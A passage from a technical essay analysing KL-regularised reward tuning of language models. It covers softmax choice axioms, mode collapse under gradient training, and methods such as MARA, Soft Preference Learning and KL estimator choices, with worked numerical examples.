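Pitis also assumes that the agent averages over the environment's chance events in the same way when it still has choices to make. An agent with at least three actions then satisfies the axioms exactly when, for some β′ > 0, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β′q) and values the menu at (1/β′) log Σ exp(β′q). That value equals the average q plus 1/β′ times the entropy of the choice.

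A third action is needed because the odds must be consistent across pairs. By the third axiom, the odds of a against b are some function ψ of the gap in value. The odds of a against b, multiplied by the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the two gaps. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. With only two actions, there are no other pairs to be consistent with, so a chooser could make the log-odds equal to the cube of the gap without breaking any axiom. With three actions valued at 0, 1 and 2, the cubic rule fails, because the two gaps of 1 give total log-odds of 2 while the single gap of 2 gives 8.

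The result depends more on the condition on values than the condition's wording suggests, and Pitis calls it a strong assumption. For two actions worth 0 at β′ = 1, the menu is worth log 2, or about 0.69. Removing either action reduces the menu's value to 0, a loss of about 0.69, so each action has a probability of 1 − exp(−0.69), or one half.

The axioms also exclude some reasonable ways of choosing, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one guess of each action's value from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest guess. Pitis gives an example where action a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and action b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The agent picks a three times as often as b. When he adds a third action that is certainly worth 3, the agent picks a only twice as often as b.

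Pitis treats the KL penalty in a remark after the theorem. The condition that would correspond to it is

log( π(a)/π(b) ) = β′(q_a − q_b) + log( π0(a)/π0(b) )

where β′ is the inverse of the KL coefficient, 1/β. This is Luce's rule with each action weighted by π0(a) exp(β′q_a). Matějka and McKay come closer to a proof for the weighted form. They require the odds between two actions to stay the same when only the outcomes of other actions change. They also require that, when two actions lead to the same outcome, the odds between them do not depend on what that outcome is. If the agent sometimes chooses each of at least three actions, these two conditions hold exactly when its choices follow a softmax with fixed weights.

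Pitis uses his axioms to decide how an agent should choose, not to describe how any existing system does. The axioms may give developers a reason to prefer the penalised objective, but they are not evidence that a trained model satisfies them. He also acknowledges that they do not explain why an agent should value its own ability to choose.

### Why the softmax form is no evidence

Every standard language model ends in a softmax, including a purely pretrained one that was never trained on a reward. Any distribution that gives every option some probability can also be written as a softmax, by defining each option's utility as the logarithm of its probability. Similarly, any tuned model π is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective with reward r(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)). Ortega and colleagues note in a footnote that, more generally, one can construct an objective that any given policy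 optimises.

The view can be tested only if the reward is specified independently of the model's output probabilities. Tang and colleagues' result for the optimum then implies that log(π(y)/π0(y)) should rise linearly with the answer's reward, with a slope of 1/β. At β = 1, the log-ratios for answers A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, one unit apart like their rewards. A tuned model might instead give the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. This model favours C and uses a softmax to produce its outputs, but its log-ratios are −1.10, −0.41 and 1.79. The first point of reward adds 0.69 and the second adds 2.20, so no value of β fits. The test needs at least three answers with different rewards, since a straight line passes through any two points.

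A researcher can run this test more easily on a language model than on a person. Someone who always orders fish may like it best or may order it from habit, and an observer can't tell which from the orders alone. The developers of a tuned model can keep the reference model and measure the habit directly. But they can't use the reward that DPO implies, because DPO computes that reward from the log-ratio itself, so the line would be straight by construction.

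The same relation holds at every token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, treat the text so far, s, as a situation and the next token, a, as an action. The KL divergence between two models' whole answers equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token, so the penalised objective is the same on either view. At the optimum,

log( π(a | s) / π0(a | s) ) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β

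Here Q(s, a) is the action value, which is the expected reward if the model writes token a and then continues optimally, minus the expected KL penalties on later tokens. V(s) is the value of the text so far and is the same for every candidate token.

Suppose answer A starts with one token and answers B and C start with another. After the shared token, the reference model writes B 75 per cent of the time and C 25 per cent. At β = 1 the shared token has an action value of log(0.75 × exp(1) + 0.25 × exp(2)), or 1.36. This exceeds 1.25, the average reward if the reference model finished the answer, because the tuned model will choose C more often than the reference model does. The token leading to A has an action value of zero, so tuning raises the probability of the shared token from 0.40 to 0.72, which is the combined share of B and C in the whole-answer optimum.

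At the optimum, the difference between a tuned model's logits for two tokens is the reference model's difference plus the gap in action value divided by β. A token may have a high logit only because it was common in the training text, so the tuned model's logits are not its utilities.

In the training method that Brown and colleagues propose, the token-level softmax relation holds by design. They define the model's estimate of Q from its own log-ratio to the reference model, so the model is always the exact softmax optimum for its current estimates, even at the start, when it is identical to the reference model and has learned nothing about the reward. Their method optimised the penalised objective about as well as PPO on summarisation and dialogue, which shows that the relation is useful for training. Showing that a finished model satisfies it would require action values measured independently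 of the model's own estimates.

### Why choices cannot fix the scale of the reward

The straight line's slope is meaningful only in the units of the reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1 give the same optimum as rewards of 0, 10 and 20 at β = 10, because r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. Pitis concludes that only the product of the reward's scale and the inverse temperature β′ can be inferred from choices. He calls any claim about the right temperature vacuous unless the reward's scale is fixed.

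In Matějka and McKay's economic model, multiplying every payoff by ten has exactly the same effect on choices as dividing the cost of information by ten. In both cases, the chooser acquires more information and makes fewer mistakes, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell which change happened. Similarly, if one language model answers more consistently than another, a larger fitted rationality parameter λ may mean that its choices respond more sharply to the same utilities, or that its utilities lie further apart.

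In reward tuning, developers know the reward's scale, because the Bradley–Terry model sets it in RLHF and the checker sets it in RLVR. A KL coefficient of 0.05 is not comparable between projects that use different reward units. Pitis points out that developers searching for good settings waste effort if they vary the reward scale and the KL coefficient separately, since only their ratio affects the optimum.

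### Ten paraphrases and one different answer

The economist Gérard Debreu gave a well-known counterexample to IIA in his 1960 review of Luce's book. In the usual version, a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The operator then adds a blue bus, identical to the red one except for its colour. The softmax rule now gives each option a probability of one third, so the train's share falls from one half to one third even though the traveller has gained no meaningfully different option.

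Pitis gives a version for language models. A model chooses among eleven answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives each answer the same probability, so the paraphrases together get about 91 per cent and the distinct answer gets 9 per cent. His remedy is the nested logit, which first chooses a group of similar answers and then an answer within that group. A parameter controls how much a group gains from having many members. The paraphrases' combined probability is 91 per cent at one extreme of the parameter, 76 per cent halfway, and 50 per cent at the other extreme, where the two meanings are equally likely.

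The KL-regularised optimum, unlike the plain softmax, weights each meaning by the total probability the reference model gives it, however many ways there are to phrase it. The figure of 91 per cent assumes a default that gives all eleven answers the same probability. If the reference model instead gives the ten paraphrases 5 per cent each and the distinct answer 50 per cent, equal rewards leave the two meanings at 50 per cent each. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* describes a coarse-graining property that makes this general. One can merge a group of options into a single option without changing the result, provided its utility is the group's free energy, the same kind of soft average as V(s) above. When all the wordings of an answer earn the same reward, that average is their common reward.

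Matějka and McKay's chooser avoids the problem for a different reason. It knows in advance that the two buses are equivalent, so it adjusts P0 to count them as one option. A reference model doesn't make this adjustment, so a meaning may keep an advantage only because people express it often.

Duplicates can also distort the reward. Pitis cites Xu and colleagues (2023), who found that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry assumption can systematically misrank answers when the candidates include many near-duplicates from one category. The KL formula then applies to a faulty reward. Pitis knows of no RLHF method that uses nested preferences and describes developing one as an open direction.

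The view is harder to defend when the prompt lists the options. Adding a paraphrase to the list changes the prompt, and so changes the reference model's probabilities for every option. Ortega and Braun's account allows for this, since a new menu may change both the default and the price of information. But the more of these changes a defender accepts, the less the view predicts about how the odds shift between menus. Experiments that vary the listed options can test whether a model's choices obey plain independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but a violation would not show that tuning missed its optimum.

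### The cost falls in training, not at the moment of choice

A person who looks for a better option spends time on each decision, but a tuned model performs the same computation for each token however far its probabilities are from the reference model's. Giving answer B instead of C saves no computation, and always giving C would take no more than mixing the three answers. The KL penalty for departing from the reference model applies only during training.

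A defender can reply that the theory never required bounded choosers to calculate their costs. An agent that weighed the benefits of thinking against its costs would face a harder problem than the original one, and the weighing would have its own costs to weigh. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that the agent pursues its utility until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. It seems to trade utility against cost only to an outside observer. So it is no objection that a language model computes no penalty while answering. But the account still requires a search, and a single pass through the network doesn't draw and reject candidate answers.

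The better reply is that the search for answers better than the default happens during training. Filtering the reference model's answers repeats that search on every request. The fine-tuning procedure from Adaptive Agents does it once and stores the result in the weights, so later samples need little or no filtering.

This reply changes who the chooser is. The developer or the training process now has the limited resources, and the model is the product of their search. The reply also leaves β with a different meaning in the two settings. Ortega and Braun's agent comes closer to always choosing the best option as its resources grow. A training run with a fixed KL coefficient converges on π*, which still gives several answers, and extra computation doesn't remove that spread. Developers choose β for reasons other than limited resources, such as distrust of the reward, and *An Adversarial Interpretation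 of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) interprets the same objective as a defence against an opponent. Even in Ortega and Braun's theory, the information cost is not a count of processor time or memory, and they leave the link between them to future work.

The idea of an interrupted search better fits runs in which developers set β to zero and stop training before the model has settled on a single best answer. More training could have reduced the spread of answers, and the remaining variation depends partly on when they stopped.

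## The view that randomness is left over from optimisation

A third view extends the idea of an interrupted search to reward-tuned models in general. On this view, the reward determines which answer is best, training moves probability towards that answer, and the remaining randomness is what the optimiser had not yet removed when training stopped. The randomness therefore reflects neither posterior uncertainty nor a trade-off between reward and effort.

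### Whether a good policy should be random

The basic argument is that the best action is not random. If one answer looks best given everything a model has learned, any other answer lowers the expected reward, even under uncertainty. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance can report "70 per cent" every time, and has no reason to answer "rain" on seven days out of ten and "dry" on the other three. The main exceptions are games such as rock–paper–scissors, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

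Variety helps someone who draws ten answers and keeps the best one, since a model without access to its earlier attempts can only vary them by chance. But developers who want variety could reward it directly instead of relying on closeness to internet text to produce it. A second attempt should be rewarded for solving the problem when the first has failed, so a near-copy of the first would earn little.

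On this view, the KL penalty is a training aid. It keeps the model sampling different answers long enough to find good ones, and it slows the model's changes so that the reward model can still score new kinds of text accurately. Neither purpose requires the randomness left in the outputs after training to mean anything.

Korbak and colleagues answer that the disagreement is about what people want a language model to be. Staying close to the original distribution is only a means for someone who wants a decision-maker, but it may be valuable in itself for someone who wants a model of a distribution over texts, such as a conversational system that draws on human knowledge. They add that the reference model can make up for a faulty reward, because the reward model then has to be accurate only on text similar to what people write. They concede that a model that sends search queries or otherwise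 acts on its surroundings should arguably settle on the single best action in each situation. Their answer concerns what developers should aim for, not whether the spread in an existing model is a posterior, which depends on what training does to the probabilities.

### How the odds move without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that picks one of several outcomes, each with its own logit. Training raises the average reward by gradient ascent, in steps so small that time is continuous. The advantage aᵢ of outcome i is its reward minus the current average. Raising the logit of outcome i slightly increases the average reward in proportion to pᵢaᵢ, so gradient ascent moves the logit at that speed, and the log-odds between two outcomes change at the rate

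d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose there are only two outcomes, the better one has probability p, and their rewards differ by Δ. The advantages are (1 − p)Δ and −pΔ, so the log-odds of the better outcome rise at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ. This rate is positive for any Δ above zero, so training never settles on a mixture. If both outcomes start at probability 0.5 and their rewards are 1 and 0.9, the initial rate is 0.05.

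The rate falls as p approaches one. If p starts at 1/2, the solution is L + (exp(L) − exp(−L))/2 = Δt, where L is the log-odds and t is the training time.

| Probability of the better answer | Time needed if Δ = 1 | Time needed if Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 541 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 5,064 |

Each tenfold reduction in the worse answer's probability takes about ten times as long as the one before, so a run of realistic length leaves some spread. In this example the odds end up growing roughly in proportion to time, rather than exponentially as Sinha and colleagues describe. Exponential growth would require a constant proportional rate.

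The result depends on the optimiser, although the paper's abstract claims otherwise. The natural gradient, which measures step size by how much the distribution changes, moves each logit at speed aᵢ, without the factor pᵢ. The log-odds then grow at a constant rate, Δ. When Δ = 1, the better answer reaches 99 per cent at time 4.6 instead of time 54. If training starts from a reference model π0, the distribution at time t is proportional to π0(y) exp(t r(y)), which is the KL-regularised optimum with β = 1/t. In the three-answer example, stopping at time 4 gives the same distribution as the optimum at β = 0.25. A model's outputs can therefore fit the formula exactly even if its developers used no KL penalty.

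### Answers with equal rewards

According to Sinha and colleagues, collapse also happens when outcomes have equal rewards. This follows if there is a third, worse outcome, but with only two outcomes their equation gives a rate of zero when Δ = 0. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 50 and 30 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the logit of the more common one rises faster because each logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. When the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, the correct answers are at 78 and 21 per cent. When it reaches 0.1 per cent, they are at about 90 and 10 per cent. Both the KL-regularised optimum and the natural gradient would keep their odds at 5 to 3.

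In theory, a KL penalty stops this drift by adding a pull back towards the reference model, which balances the pull of the reward at π*. The claim that collapse is inevitable therefore applies to training on the reward alone.

In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues, who introduced GDC, rewarded a language model with 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. The model ended up repeating "Paris" as often as possible. Repetition earned no extra reward, but it made a text less likely to miss the word by chance.

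Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which they estimate from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. This cancels the factor pᵢ, and training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. With a right-or-wrong checker, all correct answers would become equally likely, whatever their probabilities in the reference model.

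They tested the change on Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, using puzzles with many valid answers, all known in advance. After training with GRPO, samples from the model covered 16 per cent of the valid causal graphs, 32 per cent of the block structures and 10 per cent of the logical expressions. With the rescaled rewards, the figures were 44, 90 and 61 per cent. Both methods used a KL penalty and the same number of samples. The results show that a small change in the training rule can greatly alter the spread of answers. They don't show that GRPO missed its own optimum, because rescaling also changes the optimum. The method is harder to apply to free text, where two long answers are rarely identical, so their probabilities are hard to estimate by counting.

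### The update-equation argument

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes mode collapse to the way PPO and similar algorithms calculate the advantage. These algorithms compare each reward with an estimate of the average reward, which they update during training. In the post's example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two answers are equally likely at first. The estimate starts at zero, and after each answer it becomes the latest reward.

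The reward for the first "wedding" is 1 above the estimate, so the logit for "wedding" rises by 1 and its probability rises to 73 per cent. The next answer is "party", and its reward is 0.5 below the new estimate, so its logit falls by 0.5 and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82 per cent. The estimate has now dropped to 0.5, so the reward for another "wedding" is 0.5 above it, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 88 per cent. Every switch between the two answers widens the gap between their logits by another 0.5, without limit, although the model has already received both rewards.

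The post's remedy is to compare each reward with an estimate for that answer alone. Once the model has tried both answers, the estimates match the rewards and the updates stop. By then the logits have risen by 1 and 0.5, and "wedding" has a 62 per cent probability. In this simple setting, the rule adds each answer's reward to its starting logit, which gives the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 without a KL penalty.

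One reader objected that the swings come from updating the estimate too quickly and do not cause collapse. The equation of Sinha and colleagues supports this objection, since it uses the exact average and still never settles on a mixture. The more basic cause is that the objective always favours the better answer, however small its advantage. Another reader pointed out that some choices should end in certainty, such as when a warehouse robot earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a colleague. If the two actions were equally likely at first, both the post's rule and the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 would leave the harmful one with a probability of about 1 in 24,000.

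The post reports one small experiment, in which a three-layer transformer played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, it immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which was the best strategy. With the new rule, it kept mixing its moves, but the results differed between trials, and it may have been drifting towards choosing at random. In a footnote, the post's main author writes that later evidence made him think RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

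### Small steps in place of a penalty

If the penalty is only meant to keep a model from changing too much, other restraints should also work. PPO already has one, which compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that generated the latest batch of answers. Once the ratio of the two leaves a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out brings no gain. When developers optimise a model only lightly, a well-tuned PPO run may not need a KL penalty.

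As the blog post *From Estimation to Optimization* explains, clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits total drift from the reference model. Clipping slows the drift but sets no final limit on it, because small updates add up. A token whose probability grows by 20 per cent with every batch is about six times as likely after ten batches and 38 times as likely after twenty.

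Korbak and colleagues reply that clipping and early stopping act as implicit KL penalties, so one can still see the result as an updated prior. This holds for the natural gradient, where stopping at time t has the same effect as a penalty with β = 1/t. It does not hold for plain gradient ascent, which changed the odds between the two correct answers in the example from 5:3 to almost 4:1, although both earned the same reward.

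### Recipes that drop the penalty

Several recent training recipes rely on such restraints alone. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) cites two papers from the same year, by Yu and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, that recommend removing the KL penalty to improve performance. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, according to Lambert, and the Kimi recipes use no reference model. Models trained without the penalty can be competitive. *Tmax* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter model scored 33 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, and outperformed much larger models from earlier work.

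In the visual-spatial experiments, runs without the penalty collapsed easily, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the cause may lie in the type of problem. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum at β = 0.0001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by exp(10,000). If a model trained this way still gives wrong answers, they must come from unfinished training or the limits of the network, not from the penalty.

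The most pressing problem in long agent tasks is a mismatch between two copies of the model. The copy that writes the answers may lag behind the copy in training, or calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Lambert considers this mismatch a bigger source of failure than drift from the reference model. In the TMax runs, instability was absent in tasks of fewer than five turns and increased in tasks of more than ten. The GLM-5 and Kimi recipes address the mismatch by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies.

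The training schedule and the data also limit drift. The total movement depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, so when the learning rate falls to zero, the model stops changing and keeps whatever randomness it has left. In GRPO, a group of answers that all have the same reward produces no update. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and writes eight answers per prompt, 92 per cent of its groups are entirely correct and change nothing. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that among the many ways to solve a new task, training on the model's own answers favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model.

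### What the view predicts

In a run without a penalty, entropy should eventually fall as training continues, though it may rise first. In the three-answer example, if the natural gradient starts from the reference model, entropy is higher at time 1 than at the start but well below its starting value by time 4. By contrast, a penalised run that has reached π* should keep the same entropy however long it continues.

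The remaining spread should also depend on the optimiser, even when models are equally accurate. In the example with two correct answers, once the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, plain gradient ascent leaves the correct answers at 78 and 21 per cent, while the natural gradient leaves them at 62 and 37 per cent.

Repeated runs with the same settings may even end up favouring different answers. When a group of samples contains a wrong answer, training reinforces whichever correct answers happen to be in the group, so early luck can put one of them ahead. KL-penalised runs that reach π* should all end with the same probabilities for each answer. If repeated runs disagree, how often one model gives an answer depends partly on chance during its training, so that frequency cannot be taken as the model's confidence in the answer.

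## Whether tuned models reach a varied optimum

A tuned model can lose variety in two ways. The KL-regularised optimum may put nearly all its probability on one answer, so that even a perfect training run would produce a repetitive model. Or the optimum may be varied, but training may not reach it. The Bayesian and bounded-rational views are interpretations of the optimum's probabilities, so they apply to a tuned model only if training comes close to the optimum.

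### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum is not varied at common settings. At the optimum, the odds of answer a over answer b are the reference model's odds times exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β), so a small β magnifies small gaps in reward. Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer is about 3 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, it is only 2.7 times as likely.

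In RLHF, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers means the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the higher-scoring one in only 52.5 per cent of comparisons. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so at a very small β the optimum almost always favours the higher-scoring answer, even when the gap is this small.

With a right-or-wrong checker, all correct answers have the same reward, so their odds relative to one another stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In one of the paper's simulations, a correct answer that started out 15 times as likely as another was still 15 times as likely after training. Lowering β therefore does not make rarer correct solutions more likely relative to common ones.

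When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, there can be one value of β at which they are equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good groups of answers, or modes. The familiar mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. The rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. They tie when β equals the gap in reward divided by the gap in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

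| β | Odds at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the familiar mode |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the familiar mode |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 for the rarer, better mode |
| 0.05 | 22 to 1 for the rarer, better mode |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion to 1 for the rarer, better mode |

Each mode keeps at least a tenth of the two modes' combined probability as long as β is above 0.061. As β falls below that, the familiar mode soon becomes too rare to appear in any realistic number of samples.

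*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, at any β above zero. The optimum can still show little variety in practice, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is possible but nobody will ever see it.

The word "collapse" also covers two different cases. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that definition, the optimum of training with a checker is not multimodal whenever the reference model strongly favoured one correct answer, even though tuning has removed none of the variety among correct answers. Tuning does remove that variety when rewards are unequal and β is small. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes both cases as settings that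 "tend to" concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

### Writing variety into the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that developers who want variety should build it into the target. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the training program picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, the anchor z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

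r(z) + β log( π0(z) / π0(y) )

and the other answers keep their old rewards. In the formula for the optimum π0(y) now cancels, so all good answers have the same probability. In the two-mode example with β = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.7, the familiar mode keeps its reward of 0.75, while the reward of the rarer mode falls from 1.0 to 0.769. MARA therefore ignores differences in quality above the threshold. It also discards the reference model's view of which good answers are more plausible, which a Bayesian would want to keep.

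In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a learned reward model and used a second reward model to score its answers to creative questions. MARA scored 1.45 with the usual penalty and 1.60 with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, against 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA. Its average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 and 4.62, respectively, against 3.88 without MARA and 4.01 before tuning, with standard errors of about 0.25. However, a measure of difference in meaning fell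 from 0.220 before tuning to about 0.19 under every method. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules and the baseline found 6,569, but the number of structurally different clusters did not improve.

Long answers could also cause a problem, because log-probability falls with length, so among good answers MARA gives longer ones a higher reward. At β = 0.001, an answer whose log-probability is 100 lower gets 0.1 more reward.

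### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, compare the optimum with a different ideal, which they apply only to prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion. Under this ideal, if 70 per cent of raters prefer one drink and 30 per cent another, the model recommends the drinks in those proportions.

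The KL-regularised optimum matches the raters' preferences in general only if β is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. If raters are evenly split and the reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1, the tuned model also favours it by 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority answer almost disappears. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, nor would replacing KL with most other measures of divergence from the reference model.

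To find a penalty that does match the raters, they add an unknown function R(π(y)) to each answer's reward and require the optimum to be proportional to exp(r(y)). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. Its average over answers is the entropy, so the objective is the reward plus the entropy with a weight of 1, as with a uniform reference model at β = 1.

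This entropy-only objective failed when applied directly. After training with PPO, the small model OPT-1.3B wrote unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.) It failed because OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. Good text would have to score about a thousand points higher than nonsense to outweigh it. A plain softmax choice rule over all possible strings is therefore unusable, and the reference model is needed to limit the options.

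The same experiment suggests that training can stop far from the optimum. At the optimum of the entropy-only objective, perplexity should be close to the vocabulary size, which is in the tens of thousands. OPT-1.3B stopped well short of that. Llama-2-7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000, reached a perplexity of only 7.15, compared with 5.48 with the KL penalty. Its text stayed readable because it was still far from the optimum.

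Xiao and colleagues repaired the method by using the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL term elsewhere. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which make sense only for the probabilities of single tokens, since those of whole answers are far lower. To measure how closely the tuned model matched the reward model, they sampled pairs of answers and computed the KL divergence between the two models' splits of probability within each pair. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

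However, the repaired models' outputs were typically less varied. With rewards scaled for β = 0.1, the entropy of OPT-1.3B was 1.51 to 1.71, against 1.85 with the ordinary penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold makes the model favour tokens above it. The rule in effect gives a bonus for each such token, which may also be why the answers became more than twice as long.

A measure based on pairs can also exaggerate collapse. For most prompts, the reference model gave one of two sampled answers nearly all of their combined probability, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length are responsible. If a program writes either ten or twenty random digits, with equal chances, any particular ten-digit string is ten billion times as likely as any particular twenty-digit string, yet half the outputs have twenty digits. Very uneven odds between two answers therefore do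 not show that a model neglects longer answers or the opinions they express.

### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model but loosen its grip. They start from the identity

KL(π, π0) = H(π, π0) − H(π)

where the cross-entropy H(π, π0) is the average of −log π0(y) over the tuned model's answers. A single coefficient thus does two jobs. It keeps the model to text that the reference model finds likely, and it sets how much the model gains from spreading its answers out. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 20 per cent another, and the reference model is neutral, the optimum at β = 0.1 raises odds of 4 to 1 to the tenth power. The majority answer then appears 99.9999 per cent of the time.

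Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own coefficient, α:

E[r] + α H(π) − β H(π, π0)

The optimum is proportional to π0(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α), which is the ordinary formula when α equals β. When α is larger than β, the optimum is flatter than the ordinary one, because it is the ordinary one raised to the power β/α and rescaled.

In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the ordinary optimum gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. With α = 0.5 these become 0.035, 0.18 and 0.78. Answer B, which is nearly as good as C, appears more often, but so does the worthless answer A. Flattening adds variety whether or not the added answers are good, and Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines when α is large.

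They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human preferences with a DPO version of the method and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, the method matched or beat DPO with a raised decoding temperature. In six, it also beat all the other sampling methods they tried.

The mathematics experiments used 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from two test sets. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems of GSM8K, a set of school exercises, Soft Preference Learning solved 10 per cent more than DPO did in 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's probabilities less well calibrated than before tuning, while a larger α made them better calibrated than before. DPO's loss of calibration is evidence against the hope that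 it preserves the reference model's confidence, though the formula also predicts this loss at a small β.

In these experiments, as in those with MARA, changing the target usually moved the outputs in the direction the formula predicts. This suggests that the spread of a tuned model's outputs depends on more than when training stopped, but it does not show that any of the models reached its optimum.

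### Runs that end on different answers

The penalised objective is concave over distributions, so it has no local maxima below the global maximum where training could get stuck. But training adjusts a network's weights rather than the probabilities directly. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that an objective that is well-behaved over distributions can still be irregular over weights.

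The experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 directly tests whether tuned models reach the optimum, where every run should produce the two numbers with the reference model's odds. GX-Chen and colleagues report that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the likelier number under the reference model, which implies that the others settled on 2. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have been at the optimum, which would still favour 1. The runs that gave only 1 probably missed the optimum too, because 2 cannot have been extremely rare at the start if some runs settled on it. The view of randomness as a leftover predicts this kind of disagreement between runs.

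The KL penalty is probably too weak to stop a tuned model from settling on one answer. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers in the ratio 3 to 1. A model that keeps this ratio scores only β log(4/3), or 0.29β, higher than one that always gives the more common answer. At β = 0.001 the advantage is 0.0003, which the repetitive model could make up by being right 0.03 percentage points more often. Random variation between batches easily hides a difference that small.

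### Penalties that push in the wrong direction

Reward-tuning code can also contain a KL penalty that does not optimise the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two formulas for estimating the divergence from sampled text. For each token, K1 is log(π/π0) and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π0/π. Both give the true divergence when averaged over the model's own samples, but developers often prefer K3 because it fluctuates less.

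Training, however, follows the gradient of the penalty rather than its value. A change in the weights affects the average estimate of the penalty by changing both the estimate for a given answer and how often the model writes that answer. Training accounts only for the change in frequency if developers subtract the estimate from the reward, and only for the change in the estimate if they add the estimate to the loss function that the software differentiates.

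For K1 the first effect averages to zero, since

Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = 0

because probabilities always sum to one. K1 therefore works correctly in the reward, while in the loss it contributes noise and no pull towards the reference model. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π0, π) at each token, which is the divergence in the opposite direction. The popular implementations of GRPO use this version.

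| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
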